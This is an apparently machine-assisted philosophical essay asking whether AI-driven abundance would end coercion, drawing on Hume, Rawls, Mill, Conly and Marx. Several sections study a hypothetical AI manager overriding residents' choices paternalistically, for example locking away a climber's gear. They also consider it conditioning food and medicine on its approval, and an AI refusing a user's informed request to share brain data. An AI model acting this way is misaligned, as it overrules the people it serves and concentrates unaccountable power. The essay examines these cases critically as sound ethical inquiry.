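# Would Material Abundance End the Need for Coercion in AI-Managed Societies?

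## The claim that abundance ends the need for coercion

Governments that look after people's welfare sometimes make some of them worse off against their will, by taxing incomes, taking land for railways or forbidding drugs. An AI system that ran a society on its members' behalf would face similar decisions, and the prospect of a machine making them alarms many people. One reply is that the system would rarely need to coerce anyone, because advanced AI will make goods so plentiful that nobody has to lose for someone else to gain. Whether this is right depends on where coercion comes from.

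### Terms, and an example city

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 residents, a manager, meaning one or more AI systems, allocates resources and sets or enforces rules. Output per person has risen 1,000-fold, but there are 10,000 homes on the lake and 200,000 residents want one. If each home goes to one of them, 190,000 go without.

The lakeside homes are scarce because there are too few for everyone to have as much as they want without anyone else giving something up. An allocation conflict is a conflict over who gets a scarce thing. A good is abundant when meeting everyone's demand for it takes a negligible share of society's resources, as is presumably true of bread in the same city. A low unit price doesn't guarantee abundance, since people may want enormous quantities of a cheap good.

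Coercion means making people comply by force, by threat of force, or by threatening to withhold what they need or are entitled to. Withholding matters more in this city than in most because a manager that supplies everyone's food and power could make people comply without any police. A coercive trade-off is a decision that imposes a loss on someone without consent to secure a gain for others or for that same person. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), mentions authorities opening private granaries during a shortage without asking the owners. The manager would be making another such trade-off if it moved a widow out of her lake house to make room for a family of six.

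Sometimes coercion is meant to benefit the person who bears the loss. Suppose the manager locks away a resident's climbing gear because the resident is likely to break his neck. This is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices without their consent, for their own good. The climber and the manager may well have different conceptions of the good, or views of what makes a life or a society go well. It is not obvious that having more of anything would resolve their disagreement.

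### The argument and what would test it

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

1. Coercive trade-offs arise from allocation conflicts. (To test this, look at why particular coercive measures exist, and ask whether disagreement about how people should live can produce coercion by itself.)
2. Allocation conflicts arise from scarcity. (This is nearly true by definition. The open matter is how far conflict falls as shared gains grow, and here the history of countries that became rich is evidence.)
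3. Advanced AI ends scarcity. (The hard cases are land, status, and the attention, company and care of other people.)
4. So under advanced AI coercive trade-offs disappear.

The conclusion follows only if "arise from" means "arise only from". A good deal of coercion plainly does come from people wanting the same things, but it is easy to accept that and then reason as if all coercion did. Someone making this mistake typically moves from "AI will make this cheap" to "nobody will have to force anybody" without naming one coercive measure, such as a quarantine or a building code, and explaining why it exists.

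The list leaves out two assumptions. The first is that allocation conflicts have to be settled by force. It may be possible to settle any that remain peacefully, so coercion could become unnecessary even if abundance does not end every such conflict. The second is that people would receive goods unconditionally, but whoever controls the supply might attach conditions.

### What the heads of AI laboratories say

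The premise that AI will end scarcity has prominent backers. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that in the 2030s intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant", and added that "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired*, "If everything goes well, then we should be in an era of radical abundance" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

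Altman came closer to the whole argument in September 2025, in a post that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces in part. He suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might find a cure for cancer or work out how to tutor every student on earth. If computing power is limited, somebody has to decide which comes first. He answered that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build", treating more production as the way to avoid a painful choice between two groups of people. He was also making a case for a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, so he had a reason to prefer that solution. Even if there were enough computing power for both projects, somebody would have to choose again once a third was proposed.

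A more recent essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is more guarded. Amodei looks back on an earlier essay of his as "the dream of a civilization that had made it through to adulthood", one that had dealt with the risks and used AI to raise the quality of life for everyone, which is a smaller promise than an end to scarcity.

None of these remarks mentions coercion. They are forecasts about supply, with conditions attached ("theoretically", "if everything goes well"). Altman's bracketed condition, good governance, is a problem for the argument because governance includes taxing, policing and deciding between claimants. If abundance needs good governance first, it can hardly make the coercive side of governance unnecessary, at least not from the outset.

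### Hume on unlimited supply

The argument that plenty would end coercion is much older than AI, and Hume made it twice. He first made it in the *Treatise of Human Nature*, in the section *Of the origin of justice and property*, which asks why people have rules of property. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind, and injuring someone's body doesn't give the attacker the use of it. But possessions can change hands undamaged, and there are not enough of them to satisfy everyone. Because people are also selfish, and generous mainly to family and friends, possession is insecure. The remedy is a convention that each person leaves other people's goods alone provided they do the same. Ideas of property and right come after the convention and depend on it.

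Hume then argues the converse, that enough kindness in people or enough bounty in nature would "render justice useless". He thinks common experience supports this, since close friends and married couples share their possessions, and nobody claims to own the air.

The later version, in the *Enquiry*, is a fuller thought experiment in which nature provides each person, without work or uncertainty, with whatever "his most voracious appetites can want". Hume sees no reason for anyone in that world to call an object "mine", because if somebody else seizes it, "I need but stretch out my hand" to get something just as valuable. Taking something does no harm when an equal replacement is freely available, so a rule against taking has no use. Hume is writing about rules here, not force, but a rule that has no use doesn't need to be enforced. The Fraser Institute's *Justice, Conflict, and Scarcity*,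 a plain-language account of his view, describes how people come to regard the rules of property as obligations that they should enforce, by coercion if necessary.

On this reading, the test applies to one good at a time. Hume points out that some countries may have had property in water but not in land, because they had more land than their inhabitants could use and water was hard to find. Knowing that the example city is rich therefore does not help much. A resident who loses a loaf can take another, but one who loses a house on the lake cannot replace it unless the 1,000-fold rise in output also produces more lakeside land.

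In Hume's account, property rules apply in the wide range between desperate want and unlimited plenty. He says they also lapse in a famine or after a shipwreck, since people who will otherwise die may take what keeps them alive. The need for rules therefore doesn't fall steadily as supply grows. A society recovering from famine begins to need them, and would stop needing them only if it reached unlimited plenty. Knowing that output is 1,000 times today's level isn't enough to determine whether a society has reached that point or is still within the range where the rules apply, though living comfortably.

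Hume's own psychology also raises a difficulty. In the *Treatise*, he describes the desire to acquire goods for oneself and one's friends as "insatiable, perpetual, universal". If he is right, wants may grow as fast as supply. His thought experiment avoids this problem by assuming that nature provides everything the imagination can wish for, but we cannot assume the same of any actual economy.

Hume also needs to connect property with the rest of social peace, which he does by ranking the passions. Vanity, pity and love tend to bind people together, while envy and revenge do damage only intermittently and against particular persons. He concludes that once people have secured possession, "little or nothing" remains to be done for harmony. This is an early form of the premise that coercive trade-offs arise from allocation conflicts, and Hume asserts it more than he shows it. *On the Circumstances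 of Justice* (Tebble, 2016) recalls the philosopher Jonathan Harrison's reply that even amid plenty, people who were sometimes malevolent would need rules to protect them from one another. The poets Hume cites as evidence imagined a golden age without avarice, ambition and cruelty as well as without hunger, and on his telling they counted the absence of these vices the greater blessing. Their stories therefore cannot show whether plentiful food alone would bring peace.

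Scholars also dispute how much Hume meant by "justice". Many read him as talking almost exclusively about property. Cruise, in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*, defends a wider reading that includes promise-keeping and obedience to law, because rules of justice are conventions that solve collective action problems (cases where uncoordinated actions produce a result that is bad for society). The wider reading makes Hume a better theorist of justice, but neither reading supports the claim that abundance ends the need for coercion. If justice concerns only property, abundance makes property rules unnecessary but does not remove the need for a law against assault. On the wider reading, abundance would have to solve every collective action problem to make justice unnecessary, and the thought experiment deals only with goods.

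### Rawls and the second condition

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) called Hume's idea "the circumstances of justice", the name philosophers now use. These are the conditions under which people need rules of justice, and Rawls divides them into two kinds.

The objective circumstances concern people's situation. Many people share a territory. Their powers are similar enough that no single person can dominate the rest, and each is vulnerable to attack. Resources are moderately scarce, which means there is enough for joint ventures to succeed but not so much that cooperation becomes unnecessary.

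The subjective circumstances concern the people themselves. Their own plans of life, which Rawls also calls conceptions of the good, give them different ends and lead them to make conflicting claims on available resources. Their knowledge is incomplete, and anxiety, bias and absorption in their own affairs distort their judgement. Partly for that reason, they hold different religious, philosophical and political beliefs.

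Rawls summarizes this by saying that the circumstances of justice exist when people make conflicting claims to the division of social advantages under moderate scarcity. This gives some support to the abundance claim. Both conditions are required, so removing scarcity should be enough to remove the need for justice.

Conflicting aims do not follow from scarcity, so there is no reason to expect abundance to end them. Scarcity is a shortage of goods relative to demand. People's aims differ because of their plans, their beliefs and the limits of their judgement, and having more goods does not correct any of these. Either scarcity or conflicting aims can occur without the other. Two brothers who both want to farm their father's only field, but agree about everything else, face scarcity with hardly any difference in outlook. Two sects with more grain than they can eat may still disagree about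 everything.

Rawls remarks that the ideals of saints and heroes "can be as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests", so the second condition does not depend on selfishness either. Only an association of saints who agreed on a common ideal would be free of disputes about justice. In later work, which Tebble quotes, he went further and allowed that "moderate scarcity may possibly be overcome or largely mitigated" while deep differences of religious, philosophical and ethical doctrine remain. So Rawls, the best-known heir to Hume's argument, did not expect plenty to bring agreement. Whether disagreement calls for coercion when nothing is in short supply is a further question. Tebble and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen in effect hold that it does, since they say that rules of justice would still be necessary.

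### Who hands out the plenty

Hume's abundance comes unconditionally from nature, but in an AI-managed society somebody or something would supply the goods and could set conditions. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei considers what happens if AI eventually becomes so effective and cheap that human labour no longer has an economic role. One possibility he raises is a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give people huge amounts of resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately derived from human values.

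Amodei offers this as one guess among several, alongside a universal basic income and the chance that people stay economically useful. He says that every option has many possible problems, and that exploitative or dystopian outcomes are also possible. The passage is still useful here because it describes great plenty and an allocator with discretion in the same sentence, so the plenty it imagines does not make the allocator redundant.

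The computer scientist Boaz Barak discussed the passage in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). He wrote that the arrangement seems to put AI systems in the position of parents who meet their children's material needs and decide how to reward or punish them, and that such a parent "looks rather close to a benevolent dictator". He acknowledged Amodei's uncertainty. He prefers a future in which no single entity is in charge, including an AI, however good its character.

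Amodei writes only of reward, and Barak adds punishment. The addition is fair, because stopping a reward that people live on is a penalty. Rawls's condition that nobody can dominate the rest would also fail between the residents and such a manager. Hume considered a similar case, in which rational creatures live among human beings and are too weak ever to resist them. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that they would have no property against us and would keep their possessions only by our permission. Here the manager is the stronger party, so the residents depend on its permission.

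Hume considered a ruler who distributes goods by merit. He allowed that an infinitely intelligent being might do so wisely, but thought human beings could not, because merit is obscure and everyone overrates their own. A sufficiently capable AI manager might be able to judge merit accurately. It is less clear how it would stop residents from overrating themselves, and those who fared badly would presumably still object.

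How coercive Amodei's arrangement would be depends on what people receive regardless of the manager's opinion of them, which he doesn't specify. Elsewhere in the same essay, he imagines an AI whose job is to get people everything they are legally entitled to, which is quite different from deciding what to reward. Suppose that everyone in the example city has a right to food, housing and medicine, and the manager's opinion affects only who gets a house on the lake. Denying a resident that house because she displeased the manager isn't coercion, provided she had no claim to it. Now suppose that food and medicine are rewards as well. Every resident then complies under the threat of losing what they need, even though output per head is 1,000 times what it was.

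## Which kinds of coercion come from scarcity

The manager of the example city might bar a resident from a swimming pool for several reasons. It might be rationing places, protecting other swimmers from his infection, or preventing him from drowning. It might also be enforcing his neighbours' belief that nobody should bathe on a holy day, or stopping him from swimming laps in the opposite direction to everyone else. Building more pools would end the rationing, but it would not remove the risk of infection or drowning. The first step in judging whether abundance will end a coercive measure is therefore to ask what reason people give for it.

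### Five reasons for coercion

Most reasons fall into five groups.

1. Sharing out scarce things. Examples are taxes, rationing and triage, in which doctors who cannot treat everyone at once choose whom to treat first.
2. Preventing harm to others, as laws against assault and reckless driving do.
3. Protecting people from themselves. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are the standard case.
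4. Enforcing a view of the good life. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), recalls that the Puritans tried to put down music, dancing and the theatre wherever they were strong enough.
5. Coordinating on one rule, such as driving on the left.

Sharing out is the only kind of coercion defined by scarcity, and abundance affects some of its measures more than others. If feeding the city takes a thousandth of the resources it used to, the part of a tax that pays for food can shrink to match. Triage ends when there are enough human or robot surgeons. Neither change provides houses on the lake for the 190,000 people who want one but cannot have one.

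A tax can also have two reasons behind it. Mill rejected taxing alcohol only to make it harder to get, which he saw as a mild form of prohibition. But states have to raise revenue, and he thought they should tax the goods people can best spare, so he approved of taxing drink up to the point where it brings in the most money. In a city that needs hardly any revenue, that justification disappears, and anyone who still wants the tax has to defend it as a way of stopping people from drinking.

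Material abundance weakens the case for using coercion to prevent harm to others only in marginal cases. Hume's point about theft holds for goods that the victim can replace, and quarantines may become unnecessary once everyone can have a vaccine. But abundance does not remove the motive of a man who beats his brother out of jealousy, because he does not want anything that can be manufactured.

Abundance would remove the need for some coordination rules but not others. Mill thought workers were right that if everybody worked on Sundays, they would end up giving seven days' work for six days' wages. No worker could safely take the day off unless the others did, so the law might guarantee each of them that the others would stop too. Such a law has no purpose where nobody lives by wages. A rule about which side of the road to drive on would still be needed, because cars have to pass each other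 however cheap they are, but it takes little force to maintain, since hardly anyone gains by driving on the right when everyone else keeps left. The Puritans' wish to suppress dancing did not come from scarcity, so there is no obvious reason for abundance to change their minds.

A measure can save money without being a response to scarcity, though people often confuse the two. The test is whether its supporters would give it up if the shortage ended. In 2012 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, proposed to ban the sale of sugary drinks in servings above 16 ounces. A Justia commentary on the plan (2012) refers to the healthcare costs of a fatter and therefore sicker population. In the Star Tribune's *The nanny state* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defended the ban on the ground that people sometimes need others to stop them from doing foolish things. Neither argument depends on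 a shortage of soda. Cheap medicine would satisfy someone worried about healthcare costs, but Conly would still have her reason for the ban.

### What paternalism is, and Mill's objection

Paternalism needs more attention than the other reasons because plenty removes part of it. Gerald Dworkin, the American philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z under three conditions:

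- Z, or its omission, interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

Paternalistic interference can be non-coercive. Dworkin counts lying and withholding information that someone has a right to, so a manager that kept the climber at home by falsely warning of a storm would be acting paternalistically without forcing or threatening him. Suber's encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* (1999) describes the means as coercive, which fits a helmet law better than a false storm warning.

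The word "only" in the third condition is also a problem, as Dworkin recognises. A legislature may pass a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough. The reasons for a law are usually easier to classify than the law itself.

Paternalists disagree about when to interfere with people's choices. A soft paternalist would stop people only to find out whether they are acting voluntarily and know the facts, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop them even when both are true. Paternalists also disagree about whether to overrule people's goals. A weak paternalist corrects only how people pursue their goals, for example by making someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist would also overrule the goals themselves, for example by making a rider wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to safety.

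Enforcing a view of the good life can look like paternalism. Dworkin's example is dwarf tossing, a barroom contest to throw a paid, helmeted dwarf the farthest. Someone might want to ban it because it injures the dwarf, because it corrupts his character, or simply because it is wrong. A person who gives only the last reason isn't being paternalistic, because they aren't trying to benefit the dwarf.

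Mill opposed paternalism, arguing that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never for his own good, "either physical or moral". He argued that each person cares most about his own well-being and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders easily misapply to individual cases. He added that a majority legislating about private conduct is very often just following its own tastes.

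Mill allowed narrow exceptions. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill would let a passer-by seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, the passer-by may only warn him, unless the person crossing is a child, delirious, or too distracted to think.

It is unclear how much of Mill's case against paternalism would apply to a capable AI manager. A system that had known a resident for forty years would not need to rely on assumptions about people in general, and it might predict better than he could which choices he would regret. But Mill also held that a person's own way of laying out his life is best because it is his own. Dworkin's *Paternalism* separates two arguments in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. Dworkin thinks the argument from utility supports only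 a presumption against interfering, which a better-informed manager could overcome more often. Better information would not answer the argument from free choice.

### The rider's hospital bill

The public-cost argument for helmet laws is that other people pay the hospital bill when an unhelmeted rider crashes. The welfare argument is that the crash is bad for the rider.

Suppose that care after such a crash costs $500,000 and that one unhelmeted rider in 1,000 has one each year. Riding without a helmet then costs the public an average of $500 per rider per year. If the cost of care falls 1,000-fold, the hospital bill is $500 and the average is 50 cents. Nobody would send police after motorcyclists for 50 cents a year. (The figures are invented, and a 1,000-fold rise in output would not by itself guarantee an equal fall in the cost of care.)

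Lowering the price of treatment does not make the rider's injury less severe. If a crash would leave him unable to speak despite treatment costing $500,000, it would still do so if the same treatment cost $500. The welfare argument for a helmet law therefore still applies when treatment is cheap.

Two cases can show whether a supporter of a helmet law actually relies on the public-cost argument. A rider who dies instantly may cost the hospital almost nothing, so someone concerned only with public costs has little reason to want that rider to wear a helmet. The argument also fails if riders pay for their own care in advance. If neither case changes a supporter's mind, public cost was not the real reason for supporting the law.

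Mill was suspicious of the public-cost argument long before Britain had a national health service. He granted that people who harm themselves may burden others, but when they violate no specific duty and hurt no identifiable person, he called the burden an inconvenience that "society can afford to bear" for the sake of freedom. If society was going to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he preferred that it do so openly "for their own sake" rather than pretend to be protecting its claim on their services. A society with 1,000 times the output could presumably bear much more of this inconvenience.

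He thought it was tyranny for the law to punish people for idleness unless they had broken a contract or lived on public support. If the manager of the example city supports everybody, the public support exception could cover the whole population.

### Harms that medicine can and cannot undo

Better medical care might weaken the welfare argument for paternalism, though cheaper care would not. If the city's hospitals could mend a shattered leg overnight, a ban on dangerous sports would spare people only a brief injury. A ban on cigarettes would be much harder to defend if anyone could grow new lungs. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, held that compulsion is bad when its drawbacks outweigh the good it achieves, so preventing a smaller harm justifies less compulsion. Some paternalism would therefore lose its justification in a society with advanced medicine, even for people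 who accept paternalism in principle.

The argument depends on what the best treatment can restore, and there are at least three kinds of harm for which this is doubtful.

Death is the clearest example of a harm that abundance could not repair. Safer roads and vehicles, which riders may gladly choose, may make fatal crashes rarer, but no treatment helps someone who has died. Longer lives would also increase the loss from an early death. A 30-year-old rider who would otherwise have lived to 80 loses 50 years in a fatal crash. If medicine had raised his expected age at death to 530, he would lose 500 years, and the welfare argument for requiring him to wear a helmet would be ten times as strong, measured in years.

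Addiction is harder to classify. If a pill ended it and every addict wanted the pill, it would be no worse than a broken leg. But an addict may refuse, and then the manager can keep the drug from people beforehand, treat them by force afterwards, or leave them as they are. Dworkin describes an argument for prevention that appeals to liberty, on which banning a mind-destroying drug restricts people's autonomy now to preserve it later. He compares this with Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. The argument for prevention does not depend on the price of treatment, and someone can accept it while thinking that most other paternalism is wrong.

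Altered desires pose a stranger problem. Suppose a resident takes a drug that makes her content to sit in an empty room. The manager could reverse the effect in a minute at no cost, but she refuses because she is now content. Her life is ruined by the standards she held last week, but better than ever by her present ones. A weak paternalist takes people's ends as given, and so cannot choose between the two sets of standards. Before taking the drug, she might have agreed that the manager should restore her after a month, whatever she said then. That agreement would give the manager some authority, but the woman it restored by force might not accept that she had consented.

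### Affluence and self-control

Abundance may also worsen the problems that paternalists try to prevent. The economic historian Avner Offer, in *The Challenge of Affluence* (2006), observes that since the 1940s Americans and Britons have become much richer while suffering more addiction, obesity, family breakdown and mental instability. He argues that "affluence breeds impatience, and impatience undermines well-being."

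In his account, people restrain themselves with "commitment strategies" such as saving, education and stable families. These take time to develop. Affluence brings new temptations faster than people can adapt, so they take more short-term pleasures at the expense of what they want in the long run.

Body weight is his most visible evidence. It has risen for decades in both countries, yet judging by surveys and the size of the diet industry, many people would like to weigh less. It would be odd for them to spend so much money trying to undo the result if they were eating as much as they thought best. He also shows that radios, televisions and other appliances that take up time spread through households much faster than washing machines and vacuum cleaners, which save it. This is weaker evidence, since people might sensibly prefer entertainment.

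In a review of Offer's *The Challenge of Affluence*, John Lunn of Hope College argues that Offer dismisses economists' rational choice model too quickly. Offer rejects the economist Gary Becker's theory of addiction because nobody wants to be an addict, but Lunn points out that the same theory explains how people acquire a taste for opera. Lunn adds that governments are short-sighted too, since politicians look to the next election. His point about governments matters for whether they should intervene, but it doesn't settle whether Offer is right about consumers.

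Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Book Review Feature*, found evidence consistent with Offer's pessimism. Psychological distress had risen over time in Britain, and fatter people there and in Germany were less happy and had worse mental health. They warned, however, that cause was difficult to infer, since unhappiness might lead people to overeat, for instance, and that doing so required data following the same people over time.

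A more basic problem is that wealth may not explain the trend. Offer accepts that, at any one time, people with more resources are better able to act prudently. He claims that prudence declines as a whole society gets richer, but much besides income changed after 1950. In a sympathetic review for the London Review of Books, the psychologist Barry Schwartz says that the state, churches, parents and neighbours used to restrain people more than they do now. He finds it hard to say whether affluence, capitalism, liberalism or modernity in general is responsible. The evidence gives reason to doubt that wealth cures weakness of will, but it is not enough to predict what a 1,000-fold increase in wealth would do.

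The best reply in defense of abundance is that people can obtain self-control like any other good. A scheme called Save More Tomorrow lets employees agree now to put part of each future pay rise into a pension, before they can spend it. Semaglutide and other GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite, already help many people eat less without anyone forbidding them food. A resident of the example city could presumably ask for similar help with gambling or drinking.

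Such help from technology can make coercion unjustified even when the temptation is as strong as ever. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* sets out a liberal view on which the state may use only the least intrusive feasible measure. A ban on large portions fails this test if a voluntary treatment would keep people's weight down just as well.

Such help works only for people who take it up, however. Someone too impatient to save may also be too impatient to enrol in a savings scheme, and patients who stop taking GLP-1 drugs commonly regain weight. Others do not want help. A resident who prefers gambling to staying solvent has no self-control problem to treat, even if her family thinks she does.

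### Conly's case for coercing people

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly recommends coercion for people who fail to help themselves. She argues that governments would often advance our own goals by preventing us from acting on our decisions. People tend to think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others in the same situation, and to overvalue whatever they already have. Psychologists have found these errors to be so regular that she doubts care or introspection can correct them. She agrees with Mill that you may stop a man from stepping onto a broken bridge, but says Mill failed to see how often we are all in that man's position.

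Conly does not want the state to choose people's ends. She holds that a paternalistic measure must promote a long-term goal of the people it restrains, be likely to work, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way to get the result. She thinks limits on restaurant portions pass these tests. She would also ban the manufacture of cigarettes rather than pursue individual smokers.

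Her argument does not depend on scarcity. If people misjudge risks as regularly as she says, they will do so in a rich city too. Abundance matters mainly to her test of efficiency, because it might provide a voluntary treatment that works as well and restricts freedom less.

Conly admits that some people really prefer a huge soda to better health, and that the ban makes them worse off. She compares them to drivers who could safely do 90 miles an hour but have to obey the same limit as everybody else because individual speed limits are impractical. An AI manager that knew each resident well could also change her argument, because it might make individual limits practical and let people who prefer the soda have it. Fewer people would lose out, but the remaining prohibitions would be just as coercive, and the manager would need to know an uncomfortable amount about everyone.

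Dworkin's reply to Conly, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, starts with punishment. A court can tell a reckless driver that he put other people's lives at risk, but a rider without a helmet risked only his own. Dworkin doubts that this entitles the state to condemn the rider and make an example of him. If the law goes after cigarette makers instead, they can ask why they should go to prison for selling a product that people want.

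Dworkin also denies that health comes first for everybody. Some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and mountaineers climb Everest. We give competent patients an absolute right to refuse treatment even though we know some will choose badly, and he does not see how someone who judges by consequences alone could justify that right. Conly could answer that she means to respect such priorities. But a law that restrains everyone for the sake of health puts health above whatever else they want, even if they all value health.

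The two disagree because they value liberty differently. Conly treats it as one good among others, which the state may trade for health or solvency. Dworkin reads Mill as making liberty part of what a good human life is, and thinks a state should respect it without trying to maximise it. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, objects to Conly on related grounds, arguing that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as their welfare. Material abundance cannot settle this kind of disagreement.

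Jennifer Denbow (2014), in a review of Conly's book also titled *Against autonomy*, thinks Conly has misidentified the problem in many of her examples. Restaurants enlarged their portions to increase profits, and banks made many of the bad loans. A limit on portions then looks more like a restraint on sellers than protection of customers from themselves, especially since anyone still hungry can order twice. If she is right, some apparently paternalistic laws are justified because they prevent harm to others, and abundance would remove that reason for them only if sellers no longer gained from manipulating their customers.

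### When the paternalist is an AI system

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a conflict in which nothing is in short supply. An AI that manages access to a user's brain data might refuse to share them with a company it distrusts, even though the user has weighed the risk and wants to go ahead. The paper proposes that the AI warn the user, suggest something less invasive, and then comply if the user demonstrates genuine understanding. This is close to soft paternalism, but the AI judges whether the user has understood, so an AI that is hard to satisfy could refuse indefinitely.

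*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology, sets a firmer limit. Under its proposal, an AI may offer help and information but may not override a competent person's informed refusal, even of life-saving help. It may still protect people from harm by others. This is nearly Mill's harm principle with an AI in place of society, and it leaves the AI, or whoever supervises it, to decide who is competent.

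*Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours AI that actively supports human flourishing, asks when such a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the user's longer-term good, and who has the standing to define flourishing. It names individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates, and calls these challenges underexplored. An AI manager charged with promoting welfare would need answers to both questions before it restrained anyone.

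Much of the influence would probably be gentler than restraint. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers people's motivations from their behaviour, warns that AI systems often use authoritative wording that hides subjective judgements. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real use of language models can disempower people, has a category for replies in which the AI leaves the decision to the user.

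A nudge changes how people behave without removing any of their options, as when a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) favours AI that helps people reach their own judgements over AI that designs their choices for them. Less coercion does not necessarily mean more freedom, because an AI manager that steered every resident by nudges would hardly ever need to coerce anyone, but it might control them more thoroughly than a police force could.

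Suppose that rescue is nearly free and hospitals can mend any bone. The climber whose gear the manager has locked away could still die. He knows the odds and would rather take them than live longer without climbing. Mill would give him his gear back, and the rule about informed refusal would require the same. Conly would probably agree, since the manager is overruling the climber's ends rather than helping him reach them. To justify keeping the gear, the manager would have to claim that the climber is mistaken about what makes his life worth living, and the price of a rescue is irrelevant to that claim.

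## How far larger shared gains reduce conflict

Growth is most likely to end coercion where people clash over scarce things. How much of that conflict would a 1,000-fold rise in output remove? Readers often credit Karl Marx with the boldest answer, that enough abundance would leave people nothing to fight over. The engineer Eric Drexler, writing with AI in mind, argues more modestly that people may go on wanting more, but a fair share of a vastly larger total would be too valuable to risk in a fight.

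### Marx's higher phase of communism

Marx thought scarcity explained much of history. In a passage of *The German Ideology* quoted by the political theorist Norman Geras, he says that production had always been too small for the whole of society, so a minority could develop their abilities only at the expense of the majority, who spent their lives struggling for essentials. If he was right, larger production could remove one reason for some people to live off others.

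In *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Marx describes two phases of communism. In the lower phase, society first sets aside part of what it produces for things like new equipment, schools and people who cannot work. Each worker then receives a certificate for the labour he has contributed and exchanges it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. Marx considers this an advance on capitalism but still defective, because a strong worker receives more than a weak one, and a worker with several children is poorer than a childless one who does the same job.

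In Marx's account, the higher phase of communism comes when the division of labour no longer enslaves people, work has become "life's prime want", and "all the springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly". Society can then adopt the principle "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!", and nobody has to measure contributions or enforce rations. But greater output is only one of his conditions, and scholars disagree about how much depends on it.

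### Cohen's objection

G. A. Cohen asked what would make a communist society possible if nobody forced people to work or to share, and he took Marx's answer to be abundance. In a passage quoted in *What makes communism possible* (Kandiyali, 2023), Cohen explains that on this view plenty removes the problem of who gets what at whose expense, and with it the need to impose any decision by force. This is the same claim that abundance ends coercion, made about communism rather than AI-managed societies.

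Cohen (1995), in *Self-ownership, communism, and equality*, calls relying on abundance a "technological fix" and complains that it has "served as a means of avoiding questions about justice". In a lecture called *Equality*, he recalls asking his uncle Norman, who worked on a communist journal in Prague, how justice bore on communist politics, and being told, "I'm not interested in morals." Classical Marxists saw little point in working out why equality was right because they believed it was coming anyway, partly because growing output would let everyone take what they needed from a common store without leaving anyone worse off.

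Cohen gives an example of a neglected question. In old socialist songs, workers demanded relief because they had produced society's wealth and yet were starving. But a starving person may have produced nothing, and then the person who made a loaf and the person who needs it have rival claims to it. A limitless common store would satisfy both, but with anything less, somebody has to decide between them.

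Cohen thought limitless abundance was impossible because the earth's resources would run short. Someone who expects AI to bring very cheap energy and much better recycling could reasonably doubt this. His complaint about neglected questions is harder to dismiss, because he meant abundance so great that nobody ever has to give up a want because of what others want. A 1,000-fold rise in output does not achieve that in the example city, where most of the residents who want a lakeside home still cannot have one. If they had spent the previous century expecting abundance to settle such matters, they would have no agreed rule for deciding who gets one.

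### The reply that Marx relied on motives

Kandiyali thinks Cohen misread Marx, because springs of wealth that flow "more abundantly" than they did under nineteenth-century capitalism need not be limitless. Marx and Engels call a great increase in productive power necessary for communism because they fear destitution without it. Cohen admitted that he based his interpretation partly on his memory of how communists answered objections when he was young.

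Lizárraga (2013) emphasizes this admission in *Marxismo, autopropiedad y abundancia*. Cohen grew up in the Canadian communist movement, which used a handbook by Stalin, and Lizárraga concludes that limitless abundance is more Stalin's doctrine than Marx's. He also cites the third volume of *Capital*, where Marx expects that people will always spend some of their time on necessary production.

On Kandiyali's reading, people in the higher phase find fulfilment in supplying what others need. Suppose someone would most enjoy being an architect, but her town has too many architects and too few doctors. She trains as a doctor and is glad to be useful. Output has to be high enough that people don't have to work as hard as they can just to survive, but it need not be immense, because conflict falls mainly through the change in people's motives.

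This makes Marx's view more plausible, but it also means he gives much weaker support to the claim that abundance is sufficient. If the higher phase needs people who want to serve one another, a society with the output but without the motives would still have to settle rival demands somehow. The political philosopher David Miller doubts that people have these motives strongly enough. In a review of Cohen's book for the London Review of Books (1996), he writes that people crave recognition for their unequal contributions and want to be able to choose between working hard for more money and loafing around for less, without feeling guilty. Kandiyali answers doubts of this kind by arguing that many of us already want to meet other people's needs, so the motive would only have to grow stronger. This is more plausible for a good doctor than for a million people.

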